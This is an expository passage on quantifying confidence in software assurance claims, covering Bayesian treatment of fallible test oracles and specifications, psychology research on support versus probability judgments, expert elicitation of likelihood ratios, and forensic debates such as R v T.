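In the model, a bad oracle never reports a failure, and verification against an incorrect specification always succeeds. Both assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. A correct oracle reports every failure. When the specification is correct, a perfect system occasionally fails verification and an imperfect one occasionally passes. The prior gives the system some chance of being perfect and spreads the remaining belief over possible failure probabilities. The doubt, meaning the probability that the claim is false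 after both legs succeed, is calculated from a derived formula rather than by trying out numbers in a program. The formula has twelve parameters besides the failure probability in the claim.

In the first example, verification against a correct specification is infallible, the specification is correct with probability 0.8, and the team runs 4,602 tests. Let a be the probability that the specification is wrong but the oracle is correct, and let b be the probability that both are wrong, so a + b = 0.2. With their other numbers, the formula reduces to

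doubt ≈ (0.294b + 0.0005a) / (0.44 + 0.8b + 0.143a)

The denominator is the probability that both legs succeed. Perfect systems contribute 0.44 to it, and the other two terms come from imperfect systems that pass verification because the specification is wrong. Testing with a correct oracle rejects most of these systems, including almost all that fail more than once in 1,000 demands. If the oracle is always correct when the specification is wrong (a = 0.2), the doubt is 0.02%. If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong (b = 0.2), the doubt is 9.8%. The doubt is more than 400 times higher in the second case only because the specification and the oracle are wrong together more often.

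The figure of 4,602 tests comes from a simpler calculation, which assumes that the oracle is perfect and that every failure probability is equally likely before testing. Under those assumptions, that many tests justify 99% confidence in the claim. The table lists the doubt for further examples in which verification is fallible. Covariance is the probability that the specification and the oracle are both correct, minus the product of their separate probabilities of being correct.

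| Probability correct: specification, oracle | Covariance | Doubt after verification only | Doubt after testing only | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8 | 0.06 | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.06 | 18% | 14% | 12% |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.06 | 23% | 20% | 19% |
| 0.65, 0.5 | −0.075 | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| 0.65, 0.5 | 0.075 | 12% | 13% | 9.1% |

In the first three rows, verification adds little to testing. In the fourth, which uses more optimistic assumptions about verification, two equally strong legs together leave about a third of the doubt that either leaves alone. Littlewood and Wright highlight this favourable result and call the example reasonably plausible. They give its covariance as 0.075, but in their table of probabilities the specification and oracle are both correct with probability 0.25, while independence would give 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325. The covariance is therefore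 −0.075, and the oracle is more likely to be correct when the specification is incorrect (71%) than when it is correct (38%).

That is a strange belief about an oracle derived from the specification. The last row reverses the sign in the same formula, so that errors tend to occur together, and adding the second leg reduces the doubt only from 12% or 13% to 9.1%. The example still shows how diversity can help, but the benefit depends on the second leg being sound in just those cases where the first is not. Littlewood and Wright recommend scepticism towards simply multiplying the doubts of two legs, which would give 1.4% in the fourth row.

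The pessimistic assumption about the oracle also limits how much support passed tests can give in the testing network. If a bad oracle accepts every system, the first pass has a likelihood ratio of 2.6 and the second 1.09. The combined ratio can't exceed 2.9 however many runs the team adds, because 35% of incorrect systems have a bad oracle and will pass every run.

### Favourable evidence that lowers confidence

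When errors in the specification and the oracle are very closely linked, successful verification can reduce the confidence gained from testing. If the specification and the oracle are either both correct or both wrong, and the other values are those in the first row of the table, Littlewood and Wright's formulas give a doubt that rises from 8.8% after testing alone to 10.4% after testing and verification.

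This happens because a system always passes verification against an incorrect specification but passes only half the time against a correct one, which exposes most imperfect systems. Passing verification is therefore evidence that the specification is wrong, and it raises the probability of that from about 30% after testing to 35%. In this example, a wrong specification means a bad oracle, which makes the tests worthless. Littlewood and Wright suggest that correlations this high may be implausible.

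More failure-free tests can also lower confidence in a claim. In one example, the assessor starts with 99.6% confidence, which falls to 66.8% after the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure. This happens because the prior puts nearly all the belief on systems that are good but not perfect, with an average failure probability of about 4 in 10,000. Such a system satisfies the claim, but 17,921 tests of it should produce about seven failures. When none appear, the best remaining explanations are that the system is much better than expected or that the oracle isn't detecting failures. The probability that both the specification and the oracle are wrong rises from 0.4% to 33%, and under the prior a system built from a wrong specification is probably very unreliable.

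Littlewood and Wright looked for such cases with numerical search tools and take no position on whether they would arise when experts judge real systems. An assessor who ran this example would learn that the stated beliefs imply about seven failures. If 17,921 tests without a failure would only reassure the assessor, the inputs don't represent the assessor's beliefs, and the prior for a perfect system or for a bad oracle needs to change. If the assessor would be suspicious, the next step is to plant a known fault and see whether the oracle reports it. The network can't show how often real oracles would miss it.

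## Experiments on how people judge support and probability

Filling in a Bayesian network or working out a likelihood ratio requires judging probabilities, and psychologists have documented since the 1970s that people do this badly. Bloomfield and Rushby expect these findings to make some readers doubt that engineers can use confirmation measures. They reply that people who misjudge probability are often weighing the evidence correctly, and that confirmation measures "correspond to inbuilt human faculties" for doing so. If they are right, a project can trust its assessors' judgments of how strongly a test result supports a claim, even where their estimates of the claim's probability are unreliable.

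### Linda and the rare disease

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a description of a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

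The psychologist Katya Tentori reviews this experiment and its successors in *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* Between 80% and 90% of participants ranked the longer statement as more probable than the shorter one. This is an error, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy, and people commit it even without a vivid description. Tversky and Kahneman also asked about a Mr F., picked by chance from a health survey of men in British Columbia. Most people thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack.

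The other famous error is base-rate neglect, which the rare-fault example illustrated. In the medical version, which uses the same numbers, participants chose which of 90%, 10%, 50% and 89% was closest to the probability that someone who tests positive is ill. The right choice is 10%, but the average answer was 85%.

Critics suspected that participants in the conjunction experiments had understood the question differently from the experimenters. Someone who sees the two statements about Linda together may take the shorter one to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. "Probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday English. "And" is also ambiguous, since a person who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party isn't inviting only people who are both.

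Experimenters tried to block each misreading. They added the missing option so that nobody had a reason to read it into the shorter statement. They also had people bet real money on future events and reminded them that both events must happen for the bet to pay. The error became less common, but most participants still made it. Tentori concludes that a suitable scenario can affect more than half of judgements even with careful wording. A project therefore can't expect to remove the problem just by defining "probability" clearly in its instructions to assessors.

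### Support in place of probability

In 2008 Vincenzo Crupi, Branden Fitelson and Tentori explained the error with confirmation theory. They argued that people favor the longer statement because the description supports the part about feminism. Suppose the description leaves the probability that Linda is a bank teller at 0.05 but raises the probability that she is a feminist from 0.2 to 0.8, and that the two are independent. The probability that she is both rises from 0.01 to 0.04. That is still less than the 0.05 for bank teller alone, but the likelihood ratio is about 4.1 for the longer statement and 1 for the shorter one. Someone who reported support instead of probability would rank the longer statement first.

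Linda's case can't test this explanation, because the added statement is both well supported and probable. Tentori, Crupi and Russo separated the two in four experiments in 2013. In one, participants read that O. has a degree in violin performance, and chose the most probable of three statements:

- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

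Most participants judged that the degree supported "gives music lessons" more than "owns an umbrella", but that owning an umbrella was more probable, since almost everybody has one. Of the wrong answers, 83% were the statement with music lessons and 17% were the one with the umbrella. In another scenario, people judged whether M., who is Swiss, can ski or has a driving licence. Skiing was better supported but less probable, and it accounted for 79% of the wrong answers.

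These results count against several rival explanations. If people estimated the probability of a conjunction by averaging the probabilities of its parts, the umbrella should have attracted more errors than the music lessons. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed in 2014 that people follow probability theory but with random noise in their estimates. Noise should reverse two probabilities most often when they are close together, so this model also predicts more errors for the umbrella. Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy probability judgment, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality*, challenge the noise model on experimental grounds, though they accept several of its proponents' other remarks.

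Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people make this error because they judge how representative a statement is of the evidence. Critics found the idea too vague to predict when the error would occur. In 2001 Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths made it precise by defining representativeness as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is Good's measure.

Experts make the same error in their own field. In 2018 Crupi, Tentori and two colleagues gave 82 experienced internists the case of a man with chronic anaemia whose red blood cells were of normal size. Thalassaemia trait, an inherited blood condition, typically makes the cells smaller, and alcoholism typically makes them larger, so neither diagnosis alone fits the blood test well, but the two together can explain it. When the internists ranked five options, which included each condition with and without the other, 68% ranked "thalassaemia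 trait and alcoholism" above thalassaemia trait, 60% ranked it above alcoholism, and 49% ranked it above both. An engineer who explains a normal sensor reading by two faults that cancel out could easily make the same mistake.

Bloomfield and Rushby think this interpretation refutes the charge of fallacy. Tentori concludes from the same experiments that people do make an error about probability, and that they make it because they have judged support correctly. Her position is stronger, because a bet on the longer statement can never win when a bet on the shorter one loses. It also matters more for assurance, where the decision to put a system into service depends on whether the claim is true.

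The disease problem is weaker evidence for the same interpretation. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that people choose a large number because a positive test strongly supports the claim that the person is ill. But someone who overlooked how rare the disease is and started from even odds would get 91%, and someone who mistook the 10% false-positive rate for the probability that a positive result is wrong would answer 90%. All three explanations would lead to high answers, so high answers don't show which one is right.

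### Rating draws from an urn

If people weigh evidence naturally, their ratings of support should follow one of the formulas. Tentori, Crupi, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson tested this in 2007 with 26 participants. For each participant, the experimenters secretly picked one of two urns at random. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. Ten balls were drawn one at a time, without replacement, and after each draw the participant rated the ball's impact on the hypotheses that the urn was A and that it was B.

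The formulas give different values in this task. Suppose the first four balls are all black. The first raises the probability of urn A from 0.5 to 0.667, and the fourth raises it from 0.899 to 0.953. The Eells measure falls from 0.167 for the first ball to 0.053 for the fourth, because the probability has little room left to rise. The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure rises from 0.333 to 0.385, because the likelihood ratio goes up from 2 to 2.25 as the draws remove black balls from the urn. Z rises more, from 0.333 to 0.53.

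In the original analysis, the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure predicted the ratings better than several competitors. Crupi and colleagues then tested more measures on the same data, including Z, which they had just proposed. They calculated the correlation between each participant's ten ratings and the ten values that a measure gives, and averaged the 26 correlations:

| Predictor of the ratings | Ratings for urn A | Ratings for urn B |
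|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.756 | 0.775 |
| Kemeny-Oppenheim | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| Keynes (the ratio, without the logarithm) | 0.619 | 0.557 |
| Carnap | 0.586 | 0.605 |
| Eells | 0.573 | 0.589 |
| Posterior probability | 0.488 | 0.508 |

Z and the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure both predicted the ratings much better than the posterior did, so the participants weren't simply reporting how probable each urn was. The difference between the two measures was small, and for urn A it was not statistically reliable. For the disease test, however, the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure is 0.82, close to the average answer of 85%, while Z is only 0.083. If people answer that question by judging support, Z can't be the measure they use.

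A correlation of 0.75 means that the measure accounts for a little over half of the variation in a person's ratings. The ratings tend to rise and fall with the measure, but they may not be the right size, since doubling every rating would leave the correlation unchanged. The task was also much easier than an assessor's, because the contents of the urns fix the probability of a black ball under each hypothesis. The two assessors who disagreed about static analysis had to estimate how often faulty code gets a clean result.

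### Guessing about fellow students

Tentori, Chater and Crupi (2016), in *Judging the Probability of Hypotheses Versus the Impact of Evidence*, asked whether people are better at judging the probability of a hypothesis or the impact of evidence on it. They first surveyed 100 female and 100 male students at University College London, asking questions such as whether they could ski, owned a games console or liked cigars. The answers gave them true figures for both. If 20% of the men and 4% of the women had liked cigars, for example, then learning that a student is male would raise the probability that the student likes cigars from 12% to 20%. The evidence would support the hypothesis, which would still be improbable.

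The experiment used 56 arguments, made by combining 28 hypotheses with each of two pieces of evidence, "X is a male student" and "X is a female student". Some of the hypotheses were probable given the evidence and others improbable, and the evidence could support a hypothesis, count against it or make no difference. A new group of students from the same university came to the laboratory twice, 7 to 10 days apart. On each visit they judged both the probability of every hypothesis and the impact of the evidence on it.

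Judgements of impact were more accurate than judgements of probability and changed less between visits. They also predicted the direction of the errors in the probability judgements. This fits the idea that people start from support when they judge probability, and so would tend to give too high a probability to a supported hypothesis like the one about cigars.

Mangiarulo, Pighin and colleagues (2021) found a similar distortion with simple figures. In one of their examples, a third of the figures are black and two thirds are white, but half of the circles are black. Learning that a figure is a circle raises the probability that it is black from 0.33 to 0.5, a likelihood ratio of 2, but it is then equally likely to be white. The impact of such evidence affected people's probability judgements even though they could see the relevant figures.

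Tentori suggests that people use support as a substitute for probability because the two usually agree. For example, a patient whose symptoms strongly support a diagnosis usually has the disease. The substitute works when the prior is moderate but fails when it is close to 0 or 1. Assurance claims often have priors that extreme, as the claim about the trusted old module did.

Engineers may also benefit less from judging impact than these students did, because the students had spent years among the people they were judging. An assessor has rarely seen a comparable number of faulty programs and learned which of them passed. Comparing the accuracy of the two kinds of judgement also requires choosing a formula for the true impact, and the measures disagree, as discussed earlier.

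### How natural the ability is

Some findings support the idea that the ability to judge support comes naturally. Osherson and colleagues found in 1990 that people think a property more likely to belong to all mammals if hippopotamuses and hamsters have it than if hippopotamuses and rhinoceroses do. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same reasoning when they advise adding static analysis to successful tests, and Tentori's review cites evidence that children as young as five follow such principles. The Keynes measure requires an argument and its reverse to be equally strong, but Osherson and colleagues found that people don't generally judge them that way. Mastropasqua's doctoral thesis reports two studies in which the evidence was itself uncertain, as a blurred photograph would be. People's ratings of support still correlated highly with two Bayesian measures.

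People's judgments of support depend on more than the probabilities of the evidence and the hypothesis, which are all that a confirmation measure uses. In *Determinants of confirmation*, Tentori, Crupi and Osherson (2007) showed experimentally that people sometimes give different ratings when those probabilities are the same. *Second-order probability affects hypothesis confirmation*, a later study by Tentori, Crupi and Osherson, traced such a difference to second-order probability, meaning uncertainty about a probability itself. For example, an assessor may know from a thousand trials that a tool misses 6% of faulty programs, or may only be guessing. The likelihood ratio is the same in both cases, and a score from any of the usual formulas won't reflect the difference. It may still be sensible to treat the guess differently, much as Keynes distinguished an urn with known contents from one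 with unknown contents.

People can also fail to weigh evidence against the alternative. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method that several intelligence communities promote, in which an analyst checks each item of evidence against every hypothesis. In an experiment with 227 participants, the method didn't make their probabilities more coherent. Those who used it also gave weight to evidence that did little to separate the hypotheses, an error psychologists call pseudo-diagnostic weighting. An engineer makes the same error by counting the window-opening test in favour of correct software when faulty software would pass it just as often. The method directs attention to rival hypotheses, so its users should have avoided this error if weighing evidence were as natural as Bloomfield and Rushby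 claim.

None of these studies tested safety engineers or used a task resembling the review of an assurance case. The internists came closest to professional assessors, but they ranked diagnoses in a written scenario with no patient at risk. Tentori or Crupi worked on most of the studies that favour judged support, so the evidence for it comes largely from one group of researchers.

A developer also differs from an urn in choosing what evidence to show. If an assessor knows that a company would present its best evidence, and the company presents a weak test report, the assessor can reasonably suspect that nothing better exists. A report that would slightly favour the claim if it arrived by chance may then count against it. In the experiments with urns, fellow students and circles, nobody with an interest in the result chose the evidence.

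Bloomfield and Rushby's inference is therefore reasonable only in a limited form. People can usually tell stronger evidence from weaker when they know how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Software assessors often don't know these probabilities, and the experiments give no reason to think that they have an innate ability to estimate them.

### A "probability" that expresses support

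In practice, an assessor asked for a posterior may mistakenly give a measure of support instead. Suppose only 5% of a supplier's modules have been correct, and a static analysis of the latest one is clean. As in the earlier example, a clean result has probability 0.96 if the module is correct and 0.06 if it is faulty, a likelihood ratio of 16. The posterior probability that the module is correct is about 0.46. An assessor who is impressed by the analysis and forgets the supplier's record might answer 0.94, the posterior the same evidence would give from even prior odds.

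The mistake can't be seen from the figure 0.94 alone. If the team multiplies it by 0.9 for the sideclaim, the argument carries 0.85 up to the next claim instead of 0.41. Checking the likelihood ratio of the evidence doesn't catch the error either, because the claim passes any threshold up to 16.

The same habit can also make the answer too low. An assessor who judges the old module by the rerun of its test suite and ignores its history would give 0.67 instead of 0.974. This habit leads assessors to underrate claims that were already well established and overrate doubtful ones. A project that compared the two modules by these answers would prefer the wrong one.

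Comparing the two forms of the Keynes measure can expose the substitution. The assessor's answers imply that the analysis multiplied the probability of a correct module by 0.94/0.05, or about 19. The overall probability of a clean result is 0.05 × 0.96 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 0.105, so the likelihood version gives 0.96/0.105, or about 9. The team can ask the assessor which number is wrong. This works only if the assessor estimates the probabilities of the evidence separately, without adjusting them to fit the 0.94.

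Bloomfield and Rushby hope that people who write and evaluate assurance cases will state whether they mean probability or confirmation, and will apply Bayes' rule to representative numbers in problems like the disease test. Calculating the posterior avoids asking people to judge the probability directly, which they tend to answer with support instead. The calculation still requires an estimate of how often a faulty module would get a clean analysis, and the participants who weighted evidence pseudo-diagnostically made errors in the same kind of comparison.

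## Obtaining the numbers from experts, and when they are arbitrary

Calculating a posterior from a likelihood ratio still requires two estimates: how probable the clean static analysis is if the module is correct, and how probable it is if the module is faulty. Data sometimes help with these estimates, as when a team has tried the tool on programs with known errors. For most evidence in an assurance case, people have to judge the probabilities themselves. A careful procedure can improve their judgements, but the resulting ratio may still mean very little.

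### Asking for the probabilities

Statisticians and risk analysts use set procedures, known as structured elicitation, to obtain probabilities from experts. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework a facilitator helps a group of experts to agree on one answer. The IDEA protocol (for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") averages the answers that experts give privately after a discussion. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions whose answers the analyst knew. For a likelihood ratio, a procedure built from these elements could run like this:

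1. Before the test runs, the facilitator writes down the claim, the counterclaim and exactly which result will count as the evidence. A "clean" static analysis might mean no warnings at all, or none left after the team dismissed some as false alarms, and faulty code gets the second result more often.
2. Each assessor, working alone, imagines 100 correct modules like this one and estimates how many would get the result. The assessor gives the lowest and highest figures they could defend, then a best estimate, and writes down the reasons.
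3. On a separate sheet, the assessor supposes that the module has turned out to be faulty. They list the kinds of fault that could be responsible and how likely each is, because the counterclaim is usually a mixture. Then they estimate how many of 100 such modules would still get the result, again with a range and reasons.
4. The assessor also states how probable the claim is now and how probable it would be after the result. The facilitator works out what all these answers imply and shows the assessor any conflict.
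5. The facilitator circulates everyone's figures and reasons without names. The group discusses them, starting with the figures that lie furthest apart, and each assessor then answers again in private.
6. The facilitator records every final answer with its range and reasons, and not just an average.

Assessors who are asked before the test runs don't have to imagine that they haven't seen the result. Asking for the range first helps because people who begin with a best estimate tend to stay too close to it. The private first round keeps the most senior person from setting everyone else's figure. Written reasons matter most to an independent reviewer, who can raise a defeater against a reason such as "our tool catches nearly all memory errors" but not against a number such as "3%" alone.

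### How well calibrated experts are

An expert is well calibrated if about 90% of the claims they give a probability of 90% turn out to be true. Weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained, are the usual example. Software professionals have done much worse. Magne Jørgensen and colleagues reported in 2004 that when developers gave minimum and maximum figures for a project's effort, the ranges were much too narrow for the developers' stated confidence.

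An overrun is known when the project ends, but a safety assessor who judged that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands may never learn whether that was right, because the system may not face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. There seems to be no record of how accurate safety assessors' likelihood ratios have been, and without feedback there is little reason to expect them to be accurate.

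Forensic scientists check their accuracy with black-box studies, in which practitioners judge constructed cases and only the researchers know the truth. In the best-known one, which Bradford Ulery and colleagues published in 2011, 169 fingerprint examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. They wrongly declared a match for 0.1% of the pairs from different people and wrongly ruled one out for 7.5% of the pairs from the same person. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* cautions that the choice of constructed cases is also subjective.

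### Why the counterclaim question is hardest

Engineers can usually give a well-founded estimate of how often a correct system would pass a test. They designed the test so that correct systems pass, and when one fails, they investigate and find a fault in the test rig.

To estimate the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, experts would need systems for which it is false, built by similar people in a similar way and put through the same test. Such systems are rare, because developers remove serious faults when they find them and have little reason to pay for a six-month test campaign on a system they know is bad. If the system is the only one of its kind, no comparable bad systems may exist. The assessor then has to imagine them, and will most easily imagine the faults that the test was designed to catch.

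A team can calculate how many known-bad systems would be enough. The table assumes that the test catches every one the team tries. For each number of systems, it gives the highest plausible miss rate (the share of bad systems the test misses), defined as the rate at which the test would still have a 5% chance of catching them all. It also gives the likelihood ratio at that rate, assuming a correct system always passes, and the resulting confidence of an assessor who started at 50%.

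| Known-bad systems, all caught | Highest plausible rate of bad systems passing | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 3.9 | 79% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10.5 | 91% |
| 99 | 3.0% | 34 | 97% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 100 | 99% |

A more lenient calculation starts by treating every rate as equally likely and uses the average rate instead of the worst plausible one. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 99 still takes 97 bad systems, all of them caught, and few engineering organisations have even 30.

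### One per cent or three

Many projects would like to say that they are 99% confident in a claim. For an assessor who starts at 50%, the odds have to go from 1 to 99, so the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 99. A correct system can't produce the evidence with a probability above 1, so a faulty one may produce it with a probability of at most 1/99, or about 1%. In general, the break-even value is

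P(E | ¬C) = P(E | C) × (prior odds) / (required odds)

and the evidence is good enough only if the true figure is no higher. If a correct system would produce the evidence only 80% of the time, the break-even value drops to 0.8%.

An assessor who says 1% has to be able to explain why it isn't 3%, and nobody can tell the two apart by introspection. At 3% the likelihood ratio is 33 and confidence is about 97% instead of 99%, so the probability that the claim is false is nearly three times as high. On the figures in the table, defending 3% by this standard would take a perfect record on about 100 known-bad systems, and defending 1% would take about 300.

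A team can argue for a 1% miss rate indirectly, by combining two different checks. If each check misses 10% of faulty systems, both miss 1%, provided that faulty systems that pass the first check are no more likely than others to pass the second. A team might defend a 10% miss rate with results from thirty known-bad systems. But if faulty systems that pass the first check also pass the second 30% of the time, the combined miss rate is 3%. The assessor therefore has to defend the independence of the two checks, which a shared specification or test oracle can undermine.

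A higher prior also makes the target easier to reach. Starting from 90%, the assessor needs a ratio of only 11, so a faulty system may produce the evidence up to 9% of the time. The team then has to justify the 90%, and if that figure came from intuition, the calculation still depends on an arbitrary number, now in the prior.

### Tests for an arbitrary ratio

Suppose an inspection and a test campaign together find no serious fault in a system. An assessor gave the system a 50% probability of being correct beforehand, and thinks a correct system would get this result 95% of the time and a faulty one 3% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 31.7 and the posterior probability that the system is correct is 96.9%. Four checks help to show whether the ratio means anything.

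One is the earlier consistency check between the two routes to Keynes' measure, but it can miss large errors when the evidence is strong. Suppose that the same assessor, asked directly, claims to be 99% sure of the system after the result. The ratio of posterior to prior is then 1.98. The other route, through the probability of the evidence, gives 0.95/0.49, or 1.94. Nobody would query a difference that small, but the Keynes ratio can't exceed 2 for a claim that starts at 50%, so even a large conflict barely changes it. The conflict is clear from the two routes to Good's measure, since the odds rose by a factor of 99 according to one set of answers and 31.7 according to the other. Even then, consistent answers show only that the assessor's numbers fit together, and someone could invent a set that does.

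The spread across assessors is more revealing. Suppose five assessors agree that the evidence has a 95% probability if the system is correct, but give 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% if it is faulty. Their likelihood ratios run from 190 down to 9.5. The average of the five ratios is 69, the average on a logarithmic scale is 40, and the ratio calculated from the average of the five probabilities is 24. If a project reports only one of these figures, its result depends on the averaging method it chose. If the assessors' written reasons explain the spread, for instance because two of them expect a kind of fault that the others overlooked, discussion may narrow it. If nobody can give a reason for preferring 1% to 5%, the project should report the range.

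An assessor can also move each input over the range they said they could defend, leaving the others at their best estimates:

| Input | Defensible range | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 30% to 70% | 31.7 | 93.1% to 98.7% |
| Result if the system is correct | 85% to 100% | 28 to 33 | 96.6% to 97.1% |
| Result if the system is faulty | 10% to 1% | 9.5 to 95 | 90.5% to 99.0% |

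The estimate for correct systems hardly matters, so there is no point in refining it. The estimate for faulty systems changes the ratio tenfold. The posterior ranges from 78.5% with all three inputs at their least favourable values to 99.6% with all three at their most favourable.

This uncertainty is a problem only if it could change the decision. If the project requires 90%, it would accept the system even with any one input at the worst end of its range. If it requires 99%, changing one input within its range is never enough, so the team needs more evidence whichever figure is right. The uncertainty matters for a requirement in between, such as 95%, because the result then depends on a number that nobody knows precisely. The break-even probability for 95% is 5%, so the team can ask the assessors whether as many as one faulty system in 20 could pass both the inspection and the tests, instead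 of asking for the exact probability. The one-in-20 question is easier to argue about, and data on a few dozen systems could help answer it.

The sensitivity table is a "what if" experiment of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. When the requirement is 95%, changing either the prior or the estimate for faulty systems can change the outcome, but changing the estimate for correct systems can't. The team therefore has to justify its prior as well.

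### Footwear marks in *R v T*

Forensic scientists have the longest record of reporting likelihood ratios to people outside their profession, and they have had this argument in public. The English case *R v T* (2010) started it. A jury had convicted T of murder partly because an expert from the Forensic Science Service, then England's main provider of forensic services, reported "moderate" scientific support for the view that T's Nike trainers had made the marks at the crime scene.

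*Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) explains how the expert arrived at his wording. The sole pattern was certain to match if T's shoes had made the marks. The expert put the probability of a match at 20% if they had not, because 20% of the shoes that the service had examined between 2005 and 2007 had that pattern. This gave a likelihood ratio of 5. He judged that about half of such trainers would show similar wear, which gave a ratio of 2. Including size and damage brought the combined ratio to roughly 100. On the service's scale, a ratio between 10 and 100 was "moderate support", and anything slightly higher was "moderately strong". Neither his report nor his evidence in chief contained the calculation.

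Under cross-examination, the expert said that Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with this sole over ten years, and that people in the United Kingdom had bought about 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven. The periods don't match, but on those figures roughly one pair in 380 had the pattern, which would give a ratio of about 380 instead of the 5 he had used. Both ratios come from real data, but they assume different groups of people who might have left the marks. The ratio of 5 is based on people whose shoes reach a forensic laboratory, and the ratio of 380 on anyone who buys sports shoes.

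The Court of Appeal allowed T's appeal. It objected that the expert had not set out how he reached his conclusion, and that the jury had heard figures which might have exaggerated the case against T. It also held that such calculations are only as good as their data, and that the service's collection of 8,122 shoes was no basis for them when people buy 42 million pairs a year. It did not want likelihood ratios used outside DNA and possibly other fields with a firm statistical base. It thought that saying the shoe "could have made" the mark was more precise than saying there was "moderate support".

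Redmayne and colleagues welcome the judgment's demand for openness but reject most of the rest of it. They argue that saying a shoe "could have made" the mark tells a jury almost nothing, since any shoe with the right pattern could have, and that jurors may well hear it as "probably did". The size of the collection compared with national sales is irrelevant, since opinion polls of 1,000 voters can represent millions. The question is which shoes make a fair comparison, and a collection of suspects' shoes may be a better one than national sales. They also argue that numbers make experts consistent. Without them, a cautious expert's "moderate support" could be a bolder expert's "very strong support", and a second expert would have no steps to check. In *Evidence evaluation* (2011), forensic scientists also worried that people would read the judgment as opposing the logical interpretation of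 evidence.

The court was right that a reader needs to see where the 20% came from. But an expert who drops the ratio and says "moderate support" from experience has still made some guess at how common such shoes are, and nobody can cross-examine the expert on a guess they haven't stated.

Later courts still allowed experts to express the strength of evidence in words but were uneasy about numbers. According to *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012), after *R v South* (2011) an expert could still give the verbal equivalent of a likelihood ratio when its precise value was uncertain, provided that they did not call it "scientific". In *R v Dlugosz* (2013), a group of DNA appeals whose judgment The National Archives publish, the court rejected the defence's argument that an expert without statistics should give no opinion on the strength of a match.

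A weakness of verbal scales in assurance is that nobody can multiply prior odds by "moderate support". Their categories also have sharp boundaries. If the expert in *R v T* had judged that a third of such trainers showed similar wear, instead of half, the ratio would have been about 150 and the phrase would have changed. The scale is suitably coarse, however. The ratios 99 and 33, which correspond to 1% and 3%, both fall under "moderate support", and most assessors could not defend a much finer distinction.

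### Whose ratio the expert reports

The earlier argument that a likelihood ratio is personal comes from Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Because an expert's ratio depends on the expert's choice of scenarios, weights and statistical model, they ask experts in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* to show how much any ratio they report could change under other reasonable models.

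Lund and Iyer tried this on a textbook case with ten glass fragments from a broken window and five from a suspect. Earlier authors had assumed that measurements within one window follow a normal distribution. Lund and Iyer also tried other distributions consistent with data from 49 fragments of a single pane and from 2,269 windows, and found that the choice substantially affected the ratio. Their "uncertainty pyramid" orders the sets of assumptions from loosest to strictest and gives the range of ratios under each.

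Their fingerprint example is closer to the problem of known-bad systems. They used a program to score the similarity of 10,000 pairs of simulated prints from the same finger and 100,000 pairs from different fingers. No pair from different fingers scored above 36, while pairs from the same finger scored up to 227. Taken literally, the data therefore make the ratio infinite at a score of 37. Any finite value depends on how the analyst extends the curve for different fingers beyond the highest score observed. An assessor who has never seen a bad system pass is in the same position, usually with far fewer than 100,000 observations.

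Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, argue that the main objection is a straw man, because nobody has recommended that jurors replace their own ratio with the expert's. The expert explains the basis of the ratio, lawyers challenge it, and the jury accepts, rejects or adapts it. They deny that a ratio has a "true value" from which the expert's could deviate, since a probability describes a state of knowledge. They agree that sensitivity analysis is good practice, but point out that the choice of model for one set of data often accounts for only a small part of the variation. They were also worried about the consequences of the article they were answering, because a party in an Australian case had used it 11 days after it appeared.

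The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Both want the expert to disclose assumptions, and both accept that the decision-maker may disagree. They differ mainly over what to do when data are thin. Lund and Iyer would then treat the ratio less literally. Gittelson and colleagues reply that this would let experts abandon logic where they have no data, and that even a purely qualitative opinion should rest on the same two questions about the evidence, one under each proposition. They add that evaluating evidence is generally about orders of magnitude.

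For assurance, both have a point. Asking the two questions is worthwhile even if the answers are rough, because an assessor who asks how often a bad system would pass may discover that it nearly always would. But reporting the answer as "31.7" is misleading if all the assessor knows is "between 10 and 100, and we can't justify anything narrower", and the report can say that instead.

### Current guidance, and one-off systems

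Forensic practice has since kept the likelihood ratio but now demands more from the people who assign it. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), the guidance for England and Wales, allows a ratio in numbers or words. Under this guidance, experts should identify the propositions, the data and where the data came from, and state that strong support for a proposition doesn't make it more likely than its rival. ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), an international standard, covers opinions that come directly from human judgement as well as those from statistical models.

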